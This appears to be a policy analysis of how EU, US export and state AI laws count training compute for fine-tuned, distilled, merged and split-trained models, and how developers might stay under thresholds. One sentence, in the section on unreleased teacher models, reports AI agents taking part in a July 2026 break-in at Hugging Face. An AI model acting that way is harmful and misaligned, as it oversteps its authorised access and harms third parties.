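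The European Commission set its threshold as a share of the original model's training compute, partly because a company reaches a fixed threshold with less data when it modifies a larger model. Under SB 1047, a company would reach the fixed threshold by training a 1-trillion-parameter model on 5 trillion new tokens, or a 3-trillion-parameter model on only 1.7 trillion.

The 25% rule has the opposite weakness. Someone could add 2.4 × 10^26 operations to the larger base, more than twice the compute threshold for a covered model, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The developer probably could not test in advance for the effects of that much unknown training.

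A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a percentage. A fine-tuner needs to know only its own compute and cost, and whether the base model is covered. The bill required developers of covered models to publish their safety protocols, so a base model's status would normally have been public. The amendments dropped the duty to help fine-tuners calculate a percentage, which they no longer needed.

A share makes more sense than a fixed threshold for dividing responsibility between two companies, because it compares their contributions. A company that adds 3% to somebody else's model hasn't created most of the model's dangerous abilities. But the share should have an upper limit, so that no company has to answer for another's frontier-sized training run. The agency's power to update the fixed threshold would have reduced the problem as models grew, but would not have removed it while models of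 very different sizes were on the market together.

### The objection to liability for other people's changes

Most of the recorded objections on behalf of open-weight developers came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly committee, argued that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", which would discourage them from publishing their models. It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm by third parties.

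The amendments addressed the part of this objection that concerned the shutdown duty. In the early text, the duty covered copies and derivatives on all computers, while the final text covered only those the developer controlled. thezvi regarded this as a special exemption for open models, because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

In defense of the bill's liability rules, the *Section-By-Section Summary* argued that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, and that judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. thezvi argued that if any fine-tuning at all ended the developer's responsibility, open models would in effect have no rules, because safeguards are trivial to remove.

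The second reply is convincing when someone removes safeguards, which a developer can foresee, but less convincing when a company spends $25 million on private data the developer has never seen. The Assembly committee's doubts apply to the same cases. The final standard of reasonable care helps, because a developer would not have had to guarantee that every derivative was safe, but it still leaves considerable uncertainty for a developer deciding whether to publish.

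A developer also could not have removed the risk through its licence, because the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for the developer's violations to someone else in exchange for access to its products. This would have protected small users from one-sided terms, but also stopped a developer from passing that liability to a large company that fine-tuned its model.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

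### The export rule for models built on published weights

A federal export rule issued in January 2025 used a similar percentage. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, created controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that this total included later training, such as fine-tuning. The government has since rescinded the rule.

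Published weights were exempt. BIS therefore needed to decide when a company that privately improved a published model had made something new enough to control. Two law firms describe the line differently:

- ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives it as 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever is *higher*.
- Perkins Coie gives it as more than 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations *or* more than 25%, which suggests that either is enough.

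For a base model of 10^26 operations that is also the most advanced open model, both versions give a threshold of 2.5 × 10^25. For a base of 10^27, the first gives 2.5 × 10^26, like California's June text, while the second still gives 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed threshold in the final bill. Unusually, ArentFox Schiff's version bases the percentage on the most advanced open model, regardless of which model the company modified, so the threshold would have risen for everyone whenever someone published a larger model.

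The rule would probably have caught the case that SB 1047 missed. If a company added 5 × 10^25 operations to a published 9 × 10^25 model, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26, above the general threshold. The addition would also be above the line in both versions, as long as no larger open model existed. The company would then have needed a licence or an exception to export the weights, but only if it kept them private. If it published them, the control no longer applied, whereas under SB 1047 developers had to worry most about other people's changes when they published a model.

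## Models trained from other models' outputs or weights

Most rules on derivative models are written for a company that modifies a copy of somebody else's model. But a company can also train a new model on text that an existing model wrote, without using any of its weights, or use a small model's weights as the starting point for a larger one. Both methods let a developer reach a given level of performance with less new compute. A counting rule must therefore specify how much of the older model's training compute counts toward the newer model's total.

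### How distillation works

In the most common form of distillation for language models, the developer gives the teacher a large set of questions and records its answers, often with its reasoning. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

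Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model learns from both a teacher's demonstrations and its own attempts, so it can surpass the teacher. Reincarnation is a broader term for using previously trained models to speed up the training of a new one.

The saving is the compute the student would have needed to reach the same performance without a teacher, minus the compute it used. If a student took 10^24 FLOP and a model trained from scratch would have needed 3 × 10^24, the saving is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a reduction by a factor of three. A student being smaller than its teacher doesn't necessarily mean there was a saving, because the student may also be less capable.

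### How model expansion works

In model expansion, a developer trains a small network, then builds a larger one and copies the small network's weights into part of it. The developer sets the remaining weights either by deriving them from the existing ones or by initialising them separately, then trains the larger network, which improves faster than one that starts from random weights.

Training the small network can take very little compute. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, it took 1% of the total, and the expanded model matched an ordinary model's performance using about half the compute. Counting the small network's training therefore closes almost none of the gap between the two models' compute totals.

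### The evidence behind the proposed discounts

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model through distillation, kickstarting or reincarnation can cut training compute by up to about tenfold, and that expansion saves 20% to 76%. The experiments behind these figures date from 2018 to 2024, and those on model reuse measured quite different things.

| Experiment | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
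| Kickstarting | 2018 | Matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps |
| TinyBERT | 2019 | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| DistilBERT | 2019 | 40% smaller than its teacher |
| Reincarnation | 2022 | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |
| Orca | 2023 | 10 times less compute than its teacher ChatGPT |
| MiniLLM | 2023 | Same performance as undistilled models with 60% less compute |
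| MiniMA | 2023 | Distilled from LLaMA2-7B with 50 times less compute |

Only some of these rows measure a saving at equal performance. The two BERT rows compare sizes, and the Orca row compares a student's compute with its teacher's, which is a saving only if the student performs as well. The kickstarting and reincarnation savings are measured at equal performance, but they come from reinforcement learning. MiniLLM is the most relevant experiment for a language model, and its 60% saving is a 2.5-fold reduction. The tenfold estimate is an upper limit ("up to"), so it is a poor guide to the usual case.

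The top of the range for expansion has a similar problem, because the 76% saving comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier. In the same experiments, the saving was 39% for BERT-Base and 60% for GPT-Base, two small language models. Other methods saved between 22% and about 55%. These models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the savings hold for models thousands of times larger. Pistillo and Villalobos's caveat about experiments designed for other purposes also applies here.

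They propose lowering the thresholds to match. For reused models, the EU threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP and the US threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. For expanded models, the thresholds would be 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 if the regulator wanted to allow for the largest saving. But if distillation cuts compute by a factor of 2.5, a threshold of 10^24 would cover student models equivalent to models trained from scratch with only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the level the EU chose.

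### Distilled reasoning models

In 2025, developers began to distil models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples with the help of its R1 model and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the 32-billion-parameter student, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, scored 72.6%. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning and no teacher, and that version scored 47.0%.

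Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues used far less data in *s1* (2025), fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version of the same model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google Gemini model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or seven more problems out of 30. Training the base model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 300,000 times as much.

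Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has the most direct comparison of compute use. Alibaba tried two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on the same test. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation, in which a larger model corrected the smaller model's own attempts token by token, raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours.

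That is a tenfold saving, but only on the last stage of training. Even if the chips were H100s at 50% utilisation, the reinforcement learning took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of the roughly 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, so replacing it with distillation hardly changes the total. These results are good evidence that a teacher can improve a pre-trained model's mathematical reasoning with very little compute, but they don't show that a developer can skip nine-tenths of the pre-training, which is the assumption behind a tenfold lower threshold.

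Adding the teacher's compute to the student's wouldn't always change the student's legal status. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The base model for R1's 32-billion-parameter student took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 6.8 × 10^24, still below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### What the EU counts

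Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the EU guidelines, when no official text covered model reuse. Under the guidelines' annex, the provider of a student model counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If a model starts from another model's weights, its provider counts all the compute used to produce those weights.

When a developer expands a small model into a larger one, counting the compute from both training runs solves the simpler of two problems, which is that each run can be below the threshold when the total is above it. Suppose the small model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the expanded model takes another 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The full count can't correct for the second problem, which is that expansion can reduce the compute a model needs. If the second run takes only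 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 9 × 10^24 and the model stays below the threshold. But if expansion halved the compute needed, training the same model from scratch would have taken 1.8 × 10^25.

A legislature could lower the threshold for expanded models, but expansion is only one of many ways to get more capability from each operation. Better data and better training methods do the same, and no rule lowers the threshold for them. A legislature that adjusted for every efficient technique would in effect be estimating capability, so it would do better to test capability directly.

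Law firms read the guidelines differently on distillation. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that the compute count for a distilled version of a model above 10^23 FLOP must take the original model's compute into account. This conflicts with the annex when the student model comes from an unconnected company, because the annex expressly excludes the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation" in that case.

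The reading is easier to defend when one provider owns both models. The European Commission names distillation among the techniques behind its lifecycle rule, which treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. On that view, a student distilled in-house is a later stage of its teacher and has the same status. The provider could answer that the student had its own large pre-training run, which began a new model. It could also point out that the annex excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The guidelines don't settle which passage prevails.

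### A large teacher and a small student

Suppose Firm T trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Firm S, an unrelated company, trains a student from random weights with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24. One trillion of those tokens are private outputs of the teacher. Generating them took:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

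| Rule | Calculation | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| EU annex | 3 × 10^24 + 10^24 = 4 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| EU annex, if the outputs are public | 3 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| EU threshold with the teacher's training added | 5.4 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| State definitions | At most 4 × 10^24 | Below 10^26 |
| Tenfold lower thresholds | 4 × 10^24 | Above 10^24 in the EU, below 10^25 in the US |
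| Any student of a teacher above the threshold | Teacher took 5 × 10^25 | Covered in the EU, not in the US |

The last two rows are alternative proposals from Pistillo and Villalobos. Adding the teacher's training compute would multiply the student's EU total by 13.5. If Firm S had started from a cut-down copy of the teacher's weights, the annex would have required it to count the compute used to train those weights. A company can therefore avoid a large inherited total by training on the teacher's text instead of starting from its weights.

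Generating the data can still take the student over the threshold. Each trillion tokens from this teacher adds 10^24 FLOP, including tokens in samples that are later discarded. If Firm S kept only one sample in eight, Firm T's model would have generated 8 trillion tokens, and the student's total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Firm S may not be able to calculate this total because it needs the teacher's active parameter count, which most companies that sell access to their models keep secret.

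### A teacher that is never released

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "Incognito" teacher above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold. They think this plan's success depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for models that a company uses only internally.

In the EU, the answer depends first on whether the teacher is on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is outside the AI Act. She was prompted by OpenAI's report that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in its agents' July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Under the guidelines, an in-house model counts as on the market if its internal use is essential to a service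 for other people, and it is arguable whether making training data for a commercial product meets that test. If it doesn't, the regulator could still argue that the student is a later stage of the teacher, so selling the student puts the same model on the market.

Under the state laws, by contrast, a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and its developer is a frontier developer whether or not the teacher is released. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. But the student isn't a frontier model, so the developer could release it without a transparency report. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations, neither model is covered.

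### New York's distillation clause

Of the three states, only New York's legislature passed a rule specifically for distillation. The original RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, also covered models produced "by applying knowledge distillation" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the compute for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million.

A print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the enacted law in much the same terms. This definition had several limits:

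- The student had to be smaller than its teacher. A student of the same size wasn't covered.
- Reinforcement learning in which the teacher only scores the student's attempts probably wasn't supervised learning.
- The clause applied to students of models that met the 10^26 test themselves. A student's own student was outside it.
- Somebody had to judge whether the capabilities were similar, and the definition had no test for that.

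The cost condition also became weaker as compute became cheaper. $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations at a price of $100 million per 10^26, and 2.5 × 10^25 at $20 million. Firm S's student would have cost about $3 million at the higher price, so it would have stayed outside the clause even with a teacher above 10^26 operations.

The developer of a student that was a frontier model didn't necessarily have duties under the original act, which, as Cooley explains, applied only to large developers. To qualify, a company had to have spent more than $100 million on compute overall and more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model. A start-up that spent $10 million on one student would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause mattered mainly to companies that distilled their own large models, where the regulator could most easily find out about the teacher.

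The amended act has no distillation clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 with a memorandum criticising its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which bring the act closer to California's. Her quoted objection was general, so it doesn't show that anyone considered the distillation clause itself a mistake.

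Morrison Foerster summarises the amended act's counting clause as including later modifications to a preceding foundation model. An expanded model fits this clause because its developer has modified the earlier model's weights. A student model trained from random weights doesn't fit, because training it doesn't change its teacher.

### Should a teacher's compute count?

The best argument for counting the teacher's training compute is consistency. The EU counts the compute used to train inherited weights, which contributed to the new model's capabilities, and a teacher's training contributes to them too. In DeepSeek's comparison, the student gained more from training on R1's outputs than the same base model gained from its own reinforcement learning. If a threshold is meant to find capable models, it shouldn't matter much whether a model gained its capabilities through inherited weights or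 a teacher's outputs.

One reply is that a single teacher may have thousands of students. By the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama were available on Hugging Face. If a teacher of 5 × 10^25 FLOP had a thousand students and each inherited its full compute, every one would exceed the EU threshold, including a tiny model for sorting email. The problem is that a small student trained on a few thousand answers doesn't acquire most of what its teacher can do. Counting the same operations a thousand times isn't itself the problem, since the EU already does that with inherited weights. A workable rule would need a minimum size or cost for the student, as New York's rule had, or a test of what the student learned.

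Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid the inflated totals but make little sense, because a student's share would shrink whenever another company trained a model from the same teacher, even though the student hadn't changed.

Companies may also not know the teacher's compute. An API customer sees only the outputs, and the one-third rule shows how inaccurate fallback figures can be. This objection is weaker for a company that distils its own model, since it has the records. A legislature could require those companies to count the teacher and exempt everyone else. But unless the law treated affiliates as one company, a corporate group could avoid the requirement by putting the teacher and the student in separate firms.

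Text is also hard to trace once it is public, which the European Commission accepts by excluding public synthetic data. A student model's developer may have reasons to hide which model it learned from. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, criticises the US government for calling it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing but a "malicious attack" when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs. A company accused of such an attack is unlikely to identify the teacher model in a compute report.

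On balance, the case for counting the teacher's training compute toward the student is strongest where one company owns a large teacher and sells a substantial student. Where the teacher and student belong to unconnected companies, the EU's compromise of counting the compute used to generate private data is easier to apply, but it leaves out nearly all of the teacher's contribution.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

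If developers won't say where a model came from, a regulator could try to find out from the model itself. The evidence can be very strong if the regulator has the weights of both the model and its suspected source. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang test whether two models began from independent random weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Under certain assumptions about how the models were built and trained, the test gives an exact p-value, which is the chance of seeing at least this much similarity if the two starts were independent. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that wasn't independent, even after long fine-tuning. A regulator that acted on p-values below 1% would still expect about ten false alarms per thousand independent pairs.

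*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model is derived from another using only their outputs. The test gives both models the same prompts and checks whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives (precision), and it flagged 80% to 90% of all the derivatives (recall).

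Precision would be lower in a search where derivatives are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, of which 20 derive from a particular base, and the test finds 85% of the derivatives but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag 17 real derivatives and 49 unrelated models. That is good enough for deciding which developers to question, but not for imposing a fine.

Both tests are better at detecting inherited weights than distillation. A student that started from its own random weights is independent in the sense that Zhu and colleagues test, no matter how much of its training text came from the teacher. Similar outputs could indicate distillation, but two models can also give similar answers because they trained on the same public text. A positive result shows only that two models are linked, so to calculate a compute total, the regulator would still need the developer's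 records of how much data the teacher generated, including discarded samples.

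## Splitting training across stages, models and companies

A developer can stay below a compute threshold if the law doesn't add up all the pieces of its training. Developers often split training for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips in one place or a partnership between companies, but splitting could also help a company avoid the duties that apply above the threshold. Run splitting takes four main forms.

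| Form | What happens | EU rule that catches it | Case that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time | A developer presents one long run as several | The lifecycle rule | Small updates that never trigger a new report under the state laws |
| By entity | Several companies each train a part | "On behalf of" the provider; the consortium example | Unconnected firms that each add a third or less |
| By component | Developers train models separately, then merge them | The training of merged weights counts | Separate models that work together without merging |
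| By location | One run uses several data centres or cloud providers | The total stays the same | None in law, but no single supplier knows the total |

### Splitting by time

The EU's lifecycle rule deals with most cases where training is split over time, although a provider might dispute when the large pre-training run began. In a footnote, the European Commission describes this run as the foundational run on a large amount of data and says it may come after "smaller experimental training runs".

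Suppose a provider uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a run it calls experimental and then 8 × 10^24 on its official run. Whatever the provider calls the first run, it counts under the annex if the official run starts from its weights, and the total is then 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider discards those weights and starts again, only the 8 × 10^24 counts, because the experiment helped only through what the researchers learned.

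A provider also gains little by not reporting the total. If its model passes 10^25 FLOP and the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties apply from when the model passed the threshold, which may be long before the designation.

The states also add compute from later training to that of the original run, but splitting training can affect their reporting rules in a different way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

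Suppose a large developer has a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds another 5 × 10^25. If it releases the result as one update, it has added 25%, which it would find hard to call insubstantial. If it releases five updates of 10^25 each, each adds 5% or less. If each update is assessed separately, the developer might never have to file a new report. Legislators could prevent this by measuring the change since the last report instead of since the last version.

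### Splitting by entity

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that has another company develop a model for it and then sells the model under its own name is the provider. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

A research consortium called BigScience, coordinated by Hugging Face, trained the 2022 language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Training the 176-billion-parameter model on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM predates the AI Act, but if a similar group released it commercially in the EU today, the coordinator would probably be the provider.

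The phrase "on behalf of" is harder to apply when two companies share a plan but neither works for the other. If the second company trains the model further for its own purposes, it looks like a downstream modifier, and the one-third rule applies. The Commission would need evidence of the shared plan to treat the two companies as a consortium.

A company outside the EU can avoid being the provider by clearly excluding its model from the EU market. But if another company then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the second company becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties.

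A more basic gap is that all three state laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another subsidiary of the same parent continues training it with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, but neither subsidiary used enough compute to be a frontier developer in California.

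California could reasonably argue that the parent "initiated the training" and used the computing power through its subsidiaries. But courts normally treat a parent and its subsidiaries as separate legal persons, so the state might lose.

New York is in a better position because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include a joint venture, a syndicate or a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that follow one plan fit that description, and together they used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition. California's SB 53, which Cooley says the amended New York act closely tracks, has no entry for "person" in its list of definitions.

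The wording also matters for partners under separate ownership. Suppose the two companies each have $300 million in revenue and neither controls the other. They aren't affiliates, so neither is a large developer by itself. If New York treated them as one person, it could argue that their combined revenue of $600 million makes them a large developer that must publish a safety framework. The partners could dispute this, because the act doesn't explain how to add up revenue for such a group.

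The handover between partners doesn't trigger a transparency report in any of the three states. A developer has to publish one when it deploys a model, and "deploy" excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This exclusion makes sense for outside testers, but it also lets a partly trained model pass from one company to another without any public record. In the EU, by contrast, supplying a model to another company can count as placing it on the market.

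### Splitting by component

The EU rule on merged weights works well when one provider trains the parts, or when partners train them for a joint product. How it applies is less clear when an unconnected company merges two models published by other developers.

Suppose a company merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The merged model's cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but merging itself takes almost no compute. If the company counts as a modifier of the first model, it is unclear whether its modification includes the 6 × 10^24 FLOP that somebody else used to train the second. If it does, the company has added 100% of the original compute and becomes a provider. Otherwise, it has added almost nothing.

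The guidelines support both answers, because the rule on merged weights is part of the cumulative count, but a modifier of an ordinary model uses the narrow count. The Commission could avoid the question by relying on its legal test, since a merge that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP arguably changes its systemic risk significantly.

A company can also offer two models as one product without merging them, for instance by sending programming questions to one and medical questions to the other. The annex covers combined weights, but these two models keep separate weights. If unconnected developers trained them with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, neither model exceeds the threshold, although users might not notice that there are two.

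The state laws don't mention merging models. Their compute totals "shall include" the original training run and later modifications. This wording doesn't exclude other training, so a regulator could count the training of every model in the merge. A developer could respond that it modified only one "preceding foundation model" and that the other model's training was separate.

### Splitting by location

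A developer that splits one training run across several data centres must still count all of the run's compute towards the legal total.

Splitting a run across companies makes the total harder to check. Suppose a developer rents chips from two cloud companies and uses each for half of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run. Only the developer has records of the whole run. Each supplier has records of only 6 × 10^24 FLOP and no reason to suspect that the run exceeds the threshold.

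Large developers already train across several sites for practical reasons. Google reported in its 2023 technical paper on Gemini that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on its own chips in multiple data centres. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 on three continents, using chips from 30 independent contributors. Both companies published what they had done, as BigScience did with BLOOM, so these are examples of split training without evasion. The other companies in this section are hypothetical.

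### Two firms with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each

Suppose Firm A and Firm B each contribute 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Their combined compute exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but neither firm's share does so alone.

| Arrangement | Total under the annex | Who has systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A hires Firm B to do half the training and sells the model | 1.2 × 10^25 | Firm A |
| The firms form a consortium and train one model | 1.2 × 10^25 | Usually the coordinator |
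| Firm A publishes its model, and Firm B independently trains it further | 1.2 × 10^25 for Firm B's model, if inherited compute counts | Firm B |
| The firms train separate models and merge them for a joint product | 1.2 × 10^25 | Whichever firm or consortium markets it |
| An unconnected Firm C merges their published models | 1.2 × 10^25 | Possibly nobody |
| A service uses both models without merging them | 6 × 10^24 for each model | Nobody |

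In the fourth row, the models are assumed to share no training compute. If both started from the same 4 × 10^24 base, counting that base once would reduce the merged total to 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

If every figure were ten times larger, the same arrangements would matter under the state laws. If Firm A hires Firm B, Firm A has initiated and paid for all the training, so it is probably a frontier developer in all three states. A consortium would probably count as one person in New York and Illinois, but in California that depends on whether a court would read "person" to include the group. If Firm B independently continues training Firm A's model, there is again no frontier developer under California or New York law, and the enacted Illinois text still does not settle whether Firm B is covered.

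### How much performance does splitting cost?

Developers would have little reason to split training if it made models much worse, and legislators could worry less about it. Published results on model quality differ a lot between splitting by location and splitting by component.

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model on its share of the data for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The sites then average their changes, apply the result to a shared copy and start again from that copy.

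Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this method in *DiLoCo* (2023). With eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. Their models had at most 400 million parameters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that the method's results improved predictably with model size, and that a well-tuned version could outperform ordinary training.

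INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens with a version of this method, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly 170 times below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so it is weak evidence about the largest models. Gemini Ultra is better evidence about large models, but Google connected the sites with its own fast network. Even so, regulators have little reason to assume that a large run must take place in one building.

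Merging works well when the models share a starting point. Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned one image model many times with different settings and averaged the weights. The average was often more accurate than the best single version. But averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces one that performs badly, because the two store similar features in different places. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found a way to rearrange one network's units to match another's, but their most successful merges were of small image classifiers.

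Two firms that each train a large language model from scratch therefore can't expect to merge the models into a better one. They would normally have to start from the same base model.

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) briefly trained a shared language model, made copies, trained each copy separately on a different subject, and combined the copies' predictions when the system was in use. With 64 subjects, the combined system performed as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times the compute.

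If one provider did the same in the EU, the lifecycle rule would probably treat all the copies as one model. If each copy came from a different company, the total would depend on whether the companies were working together.

### What cash-reporting law does about splitting

American banks have faced a similar problem for decades. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and some customers try to avoid the reports by splitting their cash into smaller transactions, which is called structuring. Federal law deals with structuring in two ways.

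The first is aggregation. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The customer's reason doesn't matter, so the bank must report someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon even if they simply made two trips.

The second depends on intent. It is a crime to divide transactions to avoid the report. This covers deposits on different days and at different banks, even if no bank had anything to report and even if the money is legal.

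In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid off a casino debt with cheques of just under $10,000 from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so the government now has to prove only that the person meant to avoid the report.

The aggregation rule would also work well for training compute. "On behalf of" in the EU guidelines already plays a similar role to "by or for the same person". Compute is better added up per model than per business day, because a developer can train a model for years. The regulator also would not have to investigate motives under such a rule.

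An intent rule would help with partners who divide the work so that each stays below the threshold. But companies usually have some technical reason for where and when they train, so intent would be harder to prove than it is for a customer who splits a cash deposit among five banks in an afternoon. The cash rules also show how enforcement can go too far. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses that had broken no other law, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or money structured to hide another crime. An AI law could avoid this if the main consequence of splitting were that the regulator added the pieces together. The company would then have the duties it tried to avoid, and would be fined only if it ignored them.

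The biggest difference is that a bank handles its customers' cash and can report it independently, while a developer that owns its data centres has no equivalent third party.

### Which remedies would work?

The easiest remedy is to add affiliates' compute together. SB 53 already defines affiliates, so California would need to add only a sentence saying that a person's computing power includes that of its affiliates. This would cover the parent with two subsidiaries, and an ordinary corporate group should be able to collect the figures easily. It would not cover partners under separate ownership unless California also adopted the "acting in concert" wording.

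The state's regulators can't make this change themselves. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but the California State Assembly reports that a later version replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature.

New York has made it less useful for a group to split its spending on compute among subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster notes that the amended act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute. Splitting revenue doesn't help a group avoid the definition, because the act adds affiliates' revenue together. The disadvantage is that a new laboratory with a huge computing budget but little revenue no longer counts as a large developer.

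An anti-avoidance clause would cover arrangements that the drafters hadn't thought of. One precedent is Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act (2022), which forbids the largest online platforms to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get around that law's thresholds. A similar clause in an AI law would be most useful against partners with a written plan to stay below the threshold, and less useful against a company that could give a plausible engineering reason for splitting its training. It therefore works better as an addition to aggregation than as a replacement.

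Reports from cloud providers would give regulators a source of information other than the developer. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for American cloud providers whose foreign customers trained certain large models, and the department published a proposal in January 2024. To detect splitting, the reporting threshold would have to be well below the legal threshold, and a regulator would have to match customers across providers. In the example with two cloud companies, a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would reveal both halves, but one of 10^25 would reveal neither. However, a provider may know only how many chip-hours a customer used, not whether the customer was training a model or running one. A low reporting threshold would therefore produce many reports about companies that hadn't trained anything.

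Company-wide records would have the most detail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all its computing. For each research job, the database would record the owner, chip type, time period, code and data used, and links to any other jobs it started. For jobs that run a model, it would also record whether the output feeds into training. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

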